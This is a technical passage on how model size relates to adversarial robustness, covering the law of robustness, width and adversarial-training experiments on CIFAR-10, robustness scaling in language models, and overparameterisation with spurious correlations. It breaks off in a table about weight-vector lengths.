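About $nd$ parameters are also enough. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are very likely to be at least 1 apart. We can therefore place a smooth bump at each training point, with the label as its height, and let it fall to zero before it reaches the next point. This function fits every label, and its Lipschitz constant does not grow with $n$ or $d$. Describing it takes $n(d+1)$ numbers, because each bump needs $d$ coordinates and a height.

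### The numbers for CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has $n = 50{,}000$ training images and $d = 3{,}072$ pixel values per image, so $nd$ is about 154 million. The table gives $\sqrt{nd/p}$ for models of several sizes, first with $d = 3{,}072$ and then with $d = 40$.

| Parameters $p$ | Example | $\sqrt{nd/p}$, $d = 3{,}072$ | $\sqrt{nd/p}$, $d = 40$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | One parameter per picture | 55.4 | 6.3 |
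| 6 million | Smallest network of Bartoldson and colleagues | 5.1 | 0.6 |
| 36.5 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| 154 million | $nd$ parameters | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The bound is $\sqrt d$ times larger for a model with $n$ parameters than for one with $nd$ parameters, or about 55 times larger when $d = 3{,}072$. This ratio does not depend on the constants omitted from the law.

The individual values depend on them, and the proven constants are loose. In the version for finite classes, the proof divides $nd$ by 10,000. If we treat the ten classes as ten clusters and require 95% confidence, the formal theorem applies only with over 700,000 training pictures. The law is more useful as a guide to how smoothness scales with size than as a threshold for a particular network.

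Resisting an attack of 8/255 also doesn't require a Lipschitz constant as low as 1. On CIFAR-10, pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so a typical picture lies about 14 units of Euclidean distance from the average picture. Changing every pixel by 8/255 moves the picture by 1.74 units, an eighth of that distance. After rescaling so that the typical distance is 1, as in the examples that satisfy isoperimetry, an attacker can push an output from 1 to 0 only if $L$ is at least 8.

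If we set the hidden constants and $\sigma$ to 1, the law forces $L$ above 8 only for models with fewer than about 2.4 million parameters. If the only noise comes from flipping 1% of the $\pm1$ labels, $\sigma$ is about 0.2 and the threshold drops to 96,000. On this rough estimate, the law doesn't explain why the networks used on CIFAR-10 lack robustness, because they are too large for the law to force $L$ above 8.

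### Which dimension counts

Pixel count probably overstates the relevant dimension. In the formal bound, $d$ is divided by the isoperimetry constant $c$, which is small only if inputs vary about equally in all directions. Suppose the inputs are normally distributed and one direction accounts for a tenth of their total variance. The function that returns an input's position along this direction has $L=1$ but varies a lot, so $d/c$ is at most about 10, however many pixels there are.

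Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds with an *effective dimension* in place of $d$. They can prove this for certain curved surfaces, where the dimension of the surface replaces that of the surrounding space. They cite estimates of slightly over 10 for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet. Scale also matters, because a sphere of radius $r<1$ behaves as if its dimension were $d/r^2$.

Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with experiments on MNIST by Madry and colleagues, in which robust accuracy jumped at around 200,000 parameters and was still rising at 3 million. With 60,000 pictures and an effective dimension between 15 and 150, $nd$ is between about 1 million and 10 million. This is closer to the experimental results than the classical rule of one parameter per data point, but agreement is easier to get when the dimension can vary tenfold, and Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative.

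Bubeck and Sellke estimate that a robust ImageNet model needs 10 to 100 billion parameters, based on 14 million pictures and an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller than the 200,000 pixel values. Robustly trained ImageNet networks had 100 million to 1 billion parameters at the time, so they suggest that good robust models might not exist yet because networks are too small. But the estimate of 40 dimensions gives only 560 million parameters, which existing networks already had. Robust ImageNet classifiers also usually train on a subset of about 1.3 million pictures, which lowers either figure by a factor of about ten. The prediction depends almost entirely on the effective dimension, which nobody knows how to measure for this purpose.

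### Without isoperimetry

Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, allow any distribution of inputs within a ball of radius 1, in any norm. Fitting below the noise level then requires a Lipschitz constant of at least order $\epsilon\sqrt{n/p}$. The factor $\sqrt d$ disappears because, without isoperimetry, smooth functions need not get closer to constant as the dimension grows. They conclude that about $n$ parameters may be enough for a smooth fit on some data.

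This bound rules out very little, because it exceeds 1 only if the model has fewer parameters than data points, and such a model usually can't fit the noise. Von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) give a general reason in *The Price of Robustness*. With no assumption about the inputs, a moderately smooth function may be able to fit noise about as well as a rough one, so counting functions doesn't distinguish the two.

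Wu and colleagues also prove a bound of order $\epsilon n^{1/d}$ that holds for models of any size. As more training points fill a fixed space, neighbouring points get closer together, so the function must be steep to fit their different noisy labels, however many parameters the model has. This effect resembles the curse of sample size found by Peng and Yang, and also matters mainly in low dimensions. For CIFAR-10, $n^{1/d}$ is 1.004 with $d = 3{,}072$ and 1.3 with $d = 40$, and the proof then divides it by a constant of at least 96.

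When a data set is too large for its dimension, Wu and colleagues suggest discarding some of the data or padding the inputs with extra coordinates. It seems better to keep the data and stop training before the model fits the noise, because the theorem then doesn't apply.

### The distance to a classifier's boundary

The Lipschitz constant is an awkward measure of a classifier's robustness because multiplying the network's scores by ten makes the constant ten times larger but changes no predictions. Von Berg and colleagues instead use *class stability* $S(f)$, the average Euclidean distance from an input to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently.

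They consider a finite class of classifiers, define $p$ as the logarithm of its size, and assume that $p \ge n$ and that the inputs are isoperimetric. Suppose that even the best classifier in the class has a standard error of $R^\star > 0$, for instance because of label noise. Under mild further conditions, with high probability any classifier whose training error is at most $R^\star-\epsilon$ satisfies

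$$S(f) \lesssim \frac1\epsilon\sqrt{\frac{p}{nd}},$$

again apart from constants and logarithms. If $p$ is about $n$, the average distance is at most of order $1/\sqrt d$, so typical inputs lie close to the boundary. Keeping them at a fixed distance as $d$ grows requires $p$ of order $nd$.

This is more informative than a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, because a single steep spot far from any data could satisfy such a bound. If the average distance to the boundary is $s$, at most half of the inputs can be further than $2s$ from it.

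Real-valued parameters cause a problem for the proof because nearby parameter settings may not give similar classifiers. For example, if the score is $w\tanh(x)$, changing $w$ from 0.001 to $-0.001$ flips almost every prediction. For such models, von Berg and colleagues instead bound the average size of the score divided by its Lipschitz constant. This quantity is never larger than the class stability, so an upper bound on it doesn't prove that inputs lie close to the boundary.

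The finite theorem may be enough in practice, because computers store parameters with finitely many digits. A network with $p$ parameters of 32 bits each has at most $2^{32p}$ possible settings. The natural logarithm of this number is about $22p$, so we can use the finite theorem with $22p$ in place of $p$. On CIFAR-10, this lowers the number of parameters needed from about 154 million to about 7 million, if the other constants are 1.

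### From training data to new data

The law relates training error to the smoothness of the function, whereas robust error is the error on new data under attack. Bubeck and Sellke call the connection between the law and robust error a "fantastic open problem". *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) studies this connection for regression with squared loss.

Suppose a function has Lipschitz constant $L$ and a training error of $\hat R_0$, and an attacker can move inputs by up to $\rho$. The attacker changes each prediction by at most $L\rho$, so the robust training loss is at most $(\sqrt{\hat R_0}+L\rho)^2$. On new data, the robust loss is at least the noise level $\sigma^2$. Hence

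$$\text{robust test loss}-\text{robust training loss}\ \ge\ \sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{\hat R_0}+L\rho\big)^2.$$

A smooth model that fits noise therefore looks more robust on its training data than it is on new data. For an exact fit with $\sigma = 0.2$ and $\rho = 0.05$, the guaranteed gap is 0.0375 if $L=1$ and zero if $L=4$. The smoother model's guaranteed gap is larger because its robust training loss is lower, so a large gap does not imply a high robust test loss.

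More and colleagues then derive a lower bound on $L$ of order $n^{1/d}$, as Wu and colleagues do. They also give a bound for functions with low robust loss. This second bound depends on the attacker's radius and, apart from constants, is never stronger than $n^{1/d}$.

None of these bounds includes the number of parameters. More and colleagues note that it would enter them only through a further assumption, such as isoperimetry. Their work connects smoothness to robust loss on new data, but does not show that a larger model has a lower robust loss.

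### When a robust classifier must be more complex

Robustness may also require a larger model for reasons unrelated to fitting noise. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives problems in which a simple classifier can be accurate, but only a more complex one can be both accurate and robust.

In the easier example, each input coordinate equals the label, $+1$ or $-1$, with probability 0.51 and its opposite with probability 0.49. The sum of 10,000 coordinates favours the correct label by 200 on average, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is wrong about 2.3% of the time. An attacker who can change every coordinate by 0.5 can shift the sum by 5,000, which is nearly always enough to reverse the answer. A classifier that uses only one coordinate resists this attack but is wrong 49% of the time. Nakkiran proves that no linear classifier achieves a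 low robust error here.

Rounding every coordinate to $+1$ or $-1$ before adding undoes the attack completely, and the robust error falls to 2.3%. The conflict exists only among linear classifiers. Rounding adds no adjustable parameters, so the linear classifiers lack capacity rather than parameters, and extra weights in the same linear form would not supply it.

In Nakkiran's other example, the gap in complexity is exponential. The input contains a string of bits $z$ and an extra coordinate equal to $\varepsilon g(z)$, where $g(z)$ is the label. An ordinary classifier can read the label from the extra coordinate. An attacker with radius $\varepsilon$ can erase that coordinate, so a robust classifier has to compute $g$ from $z$. If $g$ is a random function of 50 bits, this essentially requires a table with $2^{50}$ (about $10^{15}$) entries. Nakkiran concedes that such a function is unlikely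 to occur in nature. It would also be impossible to learn from a realistic number of examples, so more capacity alone would not help.

*Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) shows that robustness can require a network of exponential size even when a flat boundary separates the classes. For example, suppose there is a point at every corner of a cube with $d-1$ dimensions, and each point has an arbitrary label. One more coordinate then raises the points labelled $+1$ slightly and lowers the others slightly.

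A flat boundary through the middle classifies all of them correctly, but an attacker can undo the tiny lift. A robust classifier therefore has to label each of the $2^{d-1}$ corners correctly without relying on the lift. The *VC dimension* of a model class is the largest number of points it can label in every possible way. If this grows only polynomially with the number of parameters, as it does for standard neural networks, then a class that can fit every labelling of the corners needs a number of parameters exponential in $d$.

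Resisting attacks on a finite training set takes far fewer parameters than resisting them on new data. Li and colleagues prove that if the classes are well separated, a network with about $Nd$ parameters can classify $N$ training points correctly under attack. If the data lie on a $k$-dimensional surface, the number needed for new data falls from exponential in $d$ to exponential in $k$, which is still very large for $k=40$.

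Yang and colleagues trained networks on the CIFAR-10 training and test pictures together and reached almost perfect robust accuracy. Their experiment therefore shows only that the networks had enough capacity for those 60,000 pictures, a task for which Li and colleagues' theorem needs only about $Nd$ parameters. The networks may not have had enough capacity for all pictures of the ten classes. Still, the exponential bound is for the worst case, and pictures of cats and trucks are presumably much more regular than arbitrary labels on the corners of a cube. Li and colleagues only conjecture that limited capacity explains the low robust accuracy of real networks.

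Garg, Jha and colleagues (2022) argue in *Overparameterization from Computational Constraints* that, for some learning tasks, learners with limited computing time need even more parameters than learners with unlimited time.

### Why these theorems can coexist with the negative ones

The positive theorems are lower bounds on size. They show that small models cannot fit the data robustly, but not that training a large model will produce a robust fit, because gradient descent may never find a robust function even if the model class contains one. Wu and colleagues say that overparameterisation is necessary but not sufficient for a smooth fit. Von Berg and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Bombari and colleagues that size is sufficient for smooth regression with certain very wide networks, but not in a random-features model.

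The exact formulas for linear regression illustrate the same point. In the model of Javanmard and colleagues, $p=d$, so the law's bound stays at about $\sqrt n$ however large the model becomes. If we rescale the inputs to have length about 1, the Lipschitz constant of the minimum-norm interpolant in the earlier example is

$$\sqrt{n\Big(1+\frac{\kappa}{\kappa-1}\Big)},\qquad \kappa=\frac pn>1.$$

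It falls towards $\sqrt{2n}$ as the model grows and never goes below that value. A linear model has only $d$ parameters, far fewer than $nd$, so it never becomes smooth in this sense. Its robust loss did fall at very large sizes, but only because the attacker's radius stayed at 0.5 while the inputs grew longer.

Smoothness is also only a proxy for robust error. The function made of bumps is smooth, fits the training data perfectly and meets the law's requirement with $n(d+1)$ parameters, but it doesn't generalise. A new random point on a high-dimensional sphere usually lies further than 1 from every training point, where the function outputs zero. Conversely, a function with a steep spot may still be robust if an attacker can't reach that spot from a typical input. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit the data with an exponentially small average squared slope, even though the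 law implies that it must be steep somewhere.

The law also applies only to models that fit noise, so early stopping could avoid the need for a large model, as Bubeck and Sellke note. A small model can be both accurate and robust if the true function is smooth and the model can represent it.

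## What happens to robustness when real networks are made larger?

The theorems about size either set a minimum number of parameters or apply only to models simple enough to solve mathematically. To find out how extra parameters affect the robustness of a trained deep network, researchers have to train networks of several sizes and attack them. The results depend on the training method. After ordinary training, larger networks are usually somewhat harder to fool than smaller ones. After adversarial training, larger networks are more accurate, but an attacker can change more of their predictions unless the penalty for unstable predictions is increased with network size.

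### Ordinary training

Gupta and colleagues suspected that earlier studies disagreed about the effect of network size because some attacks had failed unnoticed. Projected gradient descent stalls if the gradient of the loss is close to zero or the step size is badly chosen, and the evaluator then records the network as robust even though adversarial examples exist nearby. If this happened more often with large networks, they would look more robust than they are.

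To check, they built ten versions of each of three architectures by adding units to the layers. They trained a fully connected network and a convolutional network on 3,000 MNIST images, and a ResNet on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images. They then attacked 1,000 test images at five $\ell_2$ radii, up to 3.0 for the convolutional MNIST network, 1.5 for the fully connected one and 0.30 for CIFAR-10. In all three architectures, the larger networks made fewer errors under attack, even at sizes where extra parameters no longer reduced the error on unattacked images. AutoAttack gave the same trend, and a tool that checks for six known signs of a failed attack found none.

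These checks make the result more credible, but they weaken the proposed explanation for the disagreement. If gradient attacks work properly on large networks, failed attacks probably don't explain why earlier gradient-based studies found large networks robust. Some of the disagreement may come from comparing studies of different problems. One paper that Gupta and colleagues list as evidence against large networks concerns spurious features, not small changes to the input.

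In one of the earlier studies, *Overparametrization improves robustness against adversarial attacks*, Borji (2022) trained 26 small convolutional networks, with roughly 10,000 to 1 million parameters, on MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. He trained each network five times and attacked it with projected gradient descent and a weaker one-step attack. Performance rose roughly in line with size before levelling off, though some larger networks were less robust than smaller ones.

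Borji measured performance as the average of standard and robust accuracy, which can rise without any gain in robustness. For example, if standard accuracy goes from 80% to 90% and robust accuracy stays at 20%, the average goes from 50% to 55%. He therefore also divided each network's results by its standard accuracy. The relation with size weakened but did not disappear, so larger networks seem to be more robust partly, but not only, because their standard accuracy is higher.

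Von Berg and colleagues trained both small and large networks to at least 99% accuracy on the training data, which removed one difference between them. They used fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers of 128 to 2,048 units, and convolutional networks with widths of 128 to 1,024. By a simple count, the eight-layer networks for CIFAR-10 have between 0.5 million and 36 million parameters, which is more than the number of training images but fewer than the 154 million parameters that the law of robustness suggests for a smooth fit.

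For each test picture, von Berg and colleagues looked for the smallest Euclidean change, up to a length of 2, that altered the prediction. Averaged over test pictures and five training runs, this distance grew with width and then levelled off on CIFAR-10. They expected it to level off, because even the best classifier has its boundary at a finite distance from the data. The distance also grew in networks whose units can only be on or off. However, the fully connected networks got only about half of the CIFAR-10 test pictures right, so about half of the distances measure how hard it is to change a wrong answer.

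All three studies found that larger networks were more robust, but size alone gives very little protection. At the usual radius of 8/255, the ordinary WideResNet-28-10 of Raghunathan and colleagues had almost no robust accuracy. The gains Gupta and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 were against much smaller changes to the images.

### Adversarial training and perturbation stability

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry et al., 2017) introduced the modern form of adversarial training and compared networks of different sizes. Larger networks had both higher standard accuracy and higher robust accuracy, both for small convolutional networks on MNIST and for ResNets on CIFAR-10. Madry and colleagues attributed this to capacity, since a robust classifier may need a more complicated decision boundary. Researchers then widely adopted a WideResNet ten times as wide as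 the basic version.

Robust accuracy requires a network to classify the original picture correctly and to keep the same prediction under attack. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2021) asked in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* whether extra width helps with both. They define *perturbation stability* as the share of inputs whose prediction an attack cannot change. It doesn't depend on whether the prediction is right, so a network that gives every picture the same label has perfect stability.

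They trained 34-layer WideResNets on CIFAR-10 with TRADES and varied $\lambda$, which sets the strength of its penalty for predictions that change under attack. Widths are given as multiples of the basic version. A network ten times as wide has about a hundred times as many parameters, because the number of parameters between two layers grows with the product of their widths. The table gives averages over three runs at a radius of 8/255. The first three rows use the original value, $\lambda = 6$, and the last three use the value that gave each width its highest robust accuracy.

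| Width | $\lambda$ | Standard accuracy | Perturbation stability | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.26% | 69.33% | 47.81% |
| 5 | 6 | 84.44% | 68.27% | 54.45% |
| 10 | 6 | 84.90% | 67.25% | 54.18% |
| 1 | 9 | 73.78% | 71.92% | 48.01% |
| 5 | 12 | 81.59% | 72.00% | 55.61% |
| 10 | 18 | 82.21% | 72.04% | 56.43% |

At a fixed weight, extra width raises standard accuracy but lowers stability. Between widths 5 and 10 the two effects roughly cancel, so robust accuracy hardly changes. Even in the widest network (width 10), tripling the weight raises robust accuracy by 2.25 points but lowers standard accuracy by 2.69, so the trade-off between them remains.

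When each network uses the best weight for its width, perturbation stability is almost exactly 72% in all three. From width 1 to width 10, standard accuracy rises by 8.43 points and robust accuracy by 8.42. So the wide network is more robust because it classifies more pictures correctly, not because its predictions are harder to change.

The pattern was less clear with plain adversarial training, which Wu, Chen and colleagues adapted so that it also has an adjustable weight. The best robust accuracy rose from 49.24% at width 1 to 55.78% at width 10, but stability fell from 70.34% to 65.71% even after they retuned the weight. Standard accuracy rose by more than 11 points, which outweighed the loss of stability. The best weight at width 10 was the largest they tried, so a larger one might have restored more stability.

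### Why wider networks can be less stable

Wu, Chen and colleagues attribute the loss of stability to the local Lipschitz constant $L$, which is here the steepest slope of the loss within the attacker's ball around a picture. For a fully connected network with $H$ layers of $m$ units, they prove that

$$L = O\big(\sqrt{mH}\big),$$

provided that the network is wide enough, the attack is small enough and the weights stay close to their random starting values. Making the network ten times as wide therefore raises this ceiling by a factor of about 3.2.

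A higher upper bound on the Lipschitz constant allows wide networks to be steeper but does not prove that they are. The law of robustness gives a lower bound for networks that fit noisy data, and this bound falls as parameters are added. Both bounds can hold, because a wider network can represent both smoother and steeper functions, and training determines which it learns. Better evidence comes from measurements by Wu, Chen and colleagues, who estimated the slope during training from the largest gradient found in ten steps of an attack. This estimate was generally larger in wider networks.

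The distances measured by von Berg and colleagues suggest the opposite, since their wider networks were harder to disturb. One likely reason is that they compared networks that fitted the training data about equally well. With adversarial training at a fixed weight, the narrowest WideResNet reached a standard accuracy of only 76%. A network with too little capacity can keep its predictions stable by not using details needed for accuracy. Some of the apparent harm from width at $\lambda = 6$ may therefore come from the wide network fitting more of the data.

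The effect of extra parameters may also depend on where they are added. In *Robustness in Deep Learning* (2022), Zhu and colleagues prove that greater width reduces average robustness in underparameterised networks and improves it in overparameterised ones. When the weights hardly move from their starting values during training, greater depth improves robustness with one common scale of random starting weights and reduces it with a larger one.

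In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Hanxun Huang and colleagues varied the width and depth of adversarially trained networks. They found that more parameters did not necessarily help, and that reducing the capacity of the last group of layers could improve robustness. If networks that are wider overall do well, but removing parameters from late layers also helps, then total parameter count is a poor guide to robustness.

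### Parameters, data and compute

Bartoldson and colleagues varied size and data together. They trained eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 pictures, and fitted the results with

$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training pictures. More parameters reduce only the $N$ term and more pictures only the $D$ term. Neither reduces $E$. The constants $B$ and $E$ depend on how closely the synthetic pictures resemble real ones.

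The fit shows how to divide extra computation between network size and data. With good synthetic pictures, the best use of ten times as much computation is to train a network with about 3.6 times as many parameters on 2.7 times as many pictures. With the worst pictures, it is 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as many pictures. Adding parameters without adding data wastes computation. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of training computation as an earlier record-setting method, but scored one point higher under AutoAttack with a network a third of the size.

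Increasing network size, training data and computation together improves robustness only slowly. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that human-level robust accuracy would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly a billion times the computation used to train their record network. They conclude that progress will require better algorithms and architectures. Their formula predicts a loss that combines performance on clean and attacked pictures, so it cannot be used to predict how each would improve separately.

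Experiments by Wu, Chen and colleagues allow a smaller comparison of size and data. With adjusted weights, a WideResNet-34-10 scored 54.73% under AutoAttack. A WideResNet-28-10 trained with extra unlabelled images scored 60.02%, and doubling its width, which roughly quadruples its parameters, raised this to 61.84%. The extra images therefore added about five points, even though the network was slightly shallower, and the extra width added about two.

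For recent image models, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports a steady benefit from size. Averaged over six kinds of altered pictures, the success rate of attacks follows

$$\text{success rate in \%} = 141.18 - 13.39\,\log_{10}(\text{parameters}),$$

so ten times as many parameters lower it by about 13 points. However, these tests use random perturbations, masks, inserted objects, image corruptions and artistic renderings of objects. None of them searches for the worst small change to a particular picture. The paper also compares models with different architectures and training methods, and large models have often seen far more pictures than small ones. Its conclusion that parameters provide a "fundamental defensive advantage" is therefore stronger than this comparison can support.

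As networks grow, the accuracy lost to adversarial training seems to shrink quickly at first, then settle at around ten points for networks trained on the 50,000 real pictures. At $\lambda = 6$, standard accuracy in the experiments of Wu, Chen and colleagues rose by 8.2 points from width 1 to width 5, but by only half a point from width 5 to width 10. Ordinary training already reaches about 95% with a WideResNet-40-2 and improves only slightly with larger networks. The estimate of the gap is approximate because it compares networks from different papers. The record network of Bartoldson and colleagues has a much smaller gap, but it had more parameters and was also trained on 300 million synthetic pictures.

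### Language models

Language models are much larger than image classifiers, but their size has not protected them from attack. According to *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), scaling up pre-training without adversarial training has brought limited improvements in robustness, if any. Giving two OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, more computation to work out each answer did make them more robust to several kinds of attack, though not all. The extra computation also tends to improve ordinary performance, so here robustness and accuracy rose together without any change in the number of parameters.

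Adversarial training gives clearer results about size. Howe and colleagues trained Pythia language models as classifiers against GCG, an attack that uses gradients to search for a string of text that changes the model's answer. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed their public data for eight models with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, following a preregistered plan. The main task was spam detection. Canale calculated how much computation adversarial training needed to reduce the attack's success rate to 10% while keeping accuracy on unmodified text within 2 points of its starting value.

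All 16 training runs met both conditions, so the conflict was small for this task even in the smallest models. The computation needed to defend a model grew as $N^{0.60}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. The largest model has about 340 times as many parameters as the smallest, but by this formula needs about 33 times as much computation to defend. It also needs about a twelfth as many training examples. As a share of pre-training computation, the defence fell from about 0.3% to 0.03%.

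Larger models are not necessarily safer once deployed. Howe and colleagues tested every model with an attack of fixed strength, and Canale notes in a summary of their study that scaling up the attack outpaced scaling up adversarial training. A larger model may therefore be easier to defend against today's attack but still fail against a stronger one.

Other results vary with the model and the attack. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tests three reward models, which score the quality of a chatbot's answers, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The 3-billion model was generally the most robust, though attacks that insert sentences succeeded more often as size increased. Jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, show no single trend either. Canale reviews earlier results in which larger models needed fewer examples in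 the prompt before a jailbreak succeeded, models trained on human feedback became harder to attack between 2.7 and 52 billion parameters, and robustness was unrelated to size in model families between 7 and 70 billion.

*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) estimates what fraction of the examples in a prompt can have flipped labels before a language model fails at the task. With eight examples, the threshold rises from 0.44 for a model with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.51 for one with 1.5 billion. But with four examples, it is slightly higher for a model with 3 billion parameters (0.60) than for one with 7 billion (0.57), and both values exceed the highest fraction tested, one half. A model may also tolerate wrong examples because it ignores them and relies on what it learned in training, as the paper acknowledges for judging whether a text is positive or negative. Tolerating wrong examples is also a different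 property from resisting small changes in the input being classified.

### Confounds

Some of the disagreement about size comes from how researchers make the comparison, and the choice of attack can even reverse the result. Besides projected gradient descent, Wu, Chen and colleagues tested their TRADES networks with C&W and FAB, which use gradients in other ways, and Square, which searches at random without them. The table shows the networks' robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

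| Attack | Width 5, $\lambda = 6$ | Width 10, $\lambda = 6$ | Width 10, $\lambda = 18$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 54.50% | 54.23% | 56.29% |
| C&W | 53.14% | 54.02% | 54.57% |
| FAB | 52.13% | 52.68% | 54.06% |
| Square | 56.79% | 57.64% | 58.04% |

At a fixed weight $\lambda$, the wider network is slightly less robust under projected gradient descent but more robust under the other three attacks. The same reversal occurs on CIFAR-100. C&W and FAB are also the stronger attacks here, so the evidence that widening these networks can lower robust accuracy is weak. A larger $\lambda$ helps the widest network under every attack, but by less than the results under projected gradient descent suggest.

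Attacks also limit the measurements of von Berg and colleagues. They recorded a distance of 2 whenever no attack within that distance succeeded, which happened mostly with the largest networks, so they describe their values as lower bounds. But an attack can also miss a closer adversarial example, which makes the recorded distance too large.

Tuning can favour one network size over another. Researchers often chose $\lambda$ on a small network and reused it on a larger one, because training wide networks adversarially takes a lot of computing. Trying six weights at width 10 took Wu, Chen and colleagues 192 hours of computing on a graphics processor. Their faster method finds the best ratio between the clean loss and the penalty on a thin network, then adjusts $\lambda$ to keep that ratio while the wide network trains. It took 50 hours, including the tuning on the thin network, and reached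 a robust accuracy of 56.46%, about the same as the full search.

Training time matters even if every network fits the data. In the experiments of von Berg and colleagues with eight-layer networks on MNIST, the distance from the data to the decision boundary at first fell as width increased. The narrow networks needed up to seven passes through the data to reach 99% training accuracy, while the widest needed only two. Training tends to keep pushing the boundary away from the data after the network classifies the data correctly, so their longer training gave the narrow networks an advantage. When every network trained for seven passes, the distance increased with width throughout.

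The Pythia experiments have a similar problem. To keep compute comparable, Howe and colleagues gave the smallest model 60 rounds of adversarial training and the largest only 5, and they raised the strength of the training attack over those rounds. The largest model was therefore trained against strong attacks after far fewer examples, which may partly explain why it needed fewer examples.

Size is also hard to vary without changing the amount of data per parameter. With the same training set, a network with a hundred times as many parameters has a hundredth as many images per parameter. The larger network also has to train on fewer examples if the computing budget is fixed. Training networks of each size on several data sets, as Bartoldson and colleagues did, can separate the effect of size from the effect of data per parameter.

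"Larger" can mean wider, deeper or having more parameters. Multiplying the width by ten multiplies the parameters by about a hundred, while adding layers increases them only in proportion to the depth. *Bigger Is Safer* uses another measure of capacity, the size of the units with which a language model compares words. That size is the same in its models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, which is one reason their results need not follow the parameter count.

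### What this means for the claim about overparameterisation

These experiments weaken the version of the claim in which larger models are less robust. The strongest counterevidence comes from ordinary training, because von Berg and colleagues' networks all had enough parameters to fit their training data almost perfectly, and the wider ones still tended to have decision boundaries further from the test images. With adversarial training, wider networks reached higher robust accuracy once the penalty suited their width. Hassani and Javanmard's random-features model, in which extra features reduced robustness, is therefore a poor guide to networks that can learn their features.

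The adversarial training results are less conclusive about surplus parameters. A WideResNet of width 1 may be too small to classify every attacked training picture correctly, so widening it could help by supplying capacity it lacked. This is a good reason not to shrink a network in the hope of making it robust, but it does not show that parameters beyond those it needs are harmless.

These experiments don't rule out the finite-data version of the claim, which concerns the difference between ordinary and robust training of the same network, because most of them use one training method and vary the network's size. Extra pictures helped more than extra width, as expected if the data leave too much undetermined, but more data would also improve noisy estimates of a few parameters. A direct test would train networks of each size with both methods on several amounts of data. If undetermined parameters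 cause the loss of accuracy, that loss should persist in networks large enough to fit every attacked training picture, and shrink when those networks are trained on more data.

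## Does overparameterisation also explain conflicts among different kinds of robustness?

The experiments on network size mostly tested robustness to small changes in individual inputs. Larger networks usually did well in those tests, but on some data sets they had a higher worst-group error than smaller ones, despite a lower average error.

### Larger models and rare groups

In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied two image tasks with a spurious feature, meaning a property that predicts the label in the training data but not in every group. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to tell whether a person is blond. Gender is the spurious feature, since few of the blond people are men. In Waterbirds, a set of images made by pasting birds onto new backgrounds, the task is to tell waterbirds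 from landbirds, and the background is the spurious feature. Each task has four groups, one for each combination of label and spurious feature. The smallest groups, blond men and waterbirds on land, each make up about 1% of their task's training images.

Such small groups have little effect on the average training loss, so ordinary training neglects them. A common remedy is *upweighting*, which divides the loss on each example by its group's share of the data so that all groups count equally. Sagawa and colleagues trained upweighted models of many sizes. For CelebA, they varied the width of a ResNet. For Waterbirds, they computed random features from the output of a fixed, pretrained network, trained only the weights on those features, and varied the number of features.

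| Data set | Model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Narrowest network | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA | Wide networks that fit all the training data | 0% | Rises above 60% |
| Waterbirds | 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds | Models that fit all the training data | 0% | 42.4% at best |

The average test error fell as the models grew. The large models fitted the training examples from rare groups perfectly but failed on new examples from those groups, so they had apparently memorised the training examples.

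In simulations with 3,000 examples, making the model larger raised the worst-group error only if the majority groups were much larger than the minority groups and the spurious feature was informative enough compared with the *core feature*, the property that should decide the label. When Sagawa and colleagues made the groups equal in size, or replaced the spurious feature with pure noise, a large model had the lowest worst-group error.

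### Why a large model memorises the exceptions

Sagawa and colleagues explain the pattern with a linear classifier. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The core feature is normally distributed around $y$. The spurious feature is normally distributed around $y$ in the majority groups and around $-y$ in the minority groups. Each input also has $N$ noise coordinates that contain no information about the label.

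If $N$ is large, the noise vectors of different examples are almost at right angles. The classifier can therefore correct its answer on one training example by adding weight along that example's noise vector, which hardly affects its answers on other inputs. Sagawa and colleagues call this memorising. Memorising lengthens the weight vector, and training favours the shortest vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side.

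For example, suppose there are 1,000 training examples, each noise vector has length 1, the core feature has a standard deviation of 1, and the spurious feature has no noise. A classifier that uses only the spurious feature has to memorise the minority examples, while one that uses only the core feature, before memorising anything, misclassifies about 16% of all examples and gives many others too low a score. If a share $q$ of the examples belongs to the minority groups, the squared length of the shortest weight vector is about $4{,}000\,q(1-q)$ with only the spurious feature and about 460 with only the core feature.

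| Minority examples | Squared length, spurious feature only | Squared length, core feature only |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 460 |
| 50 | 190 | 460 |
| 200 | 640 | 460 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 460 |

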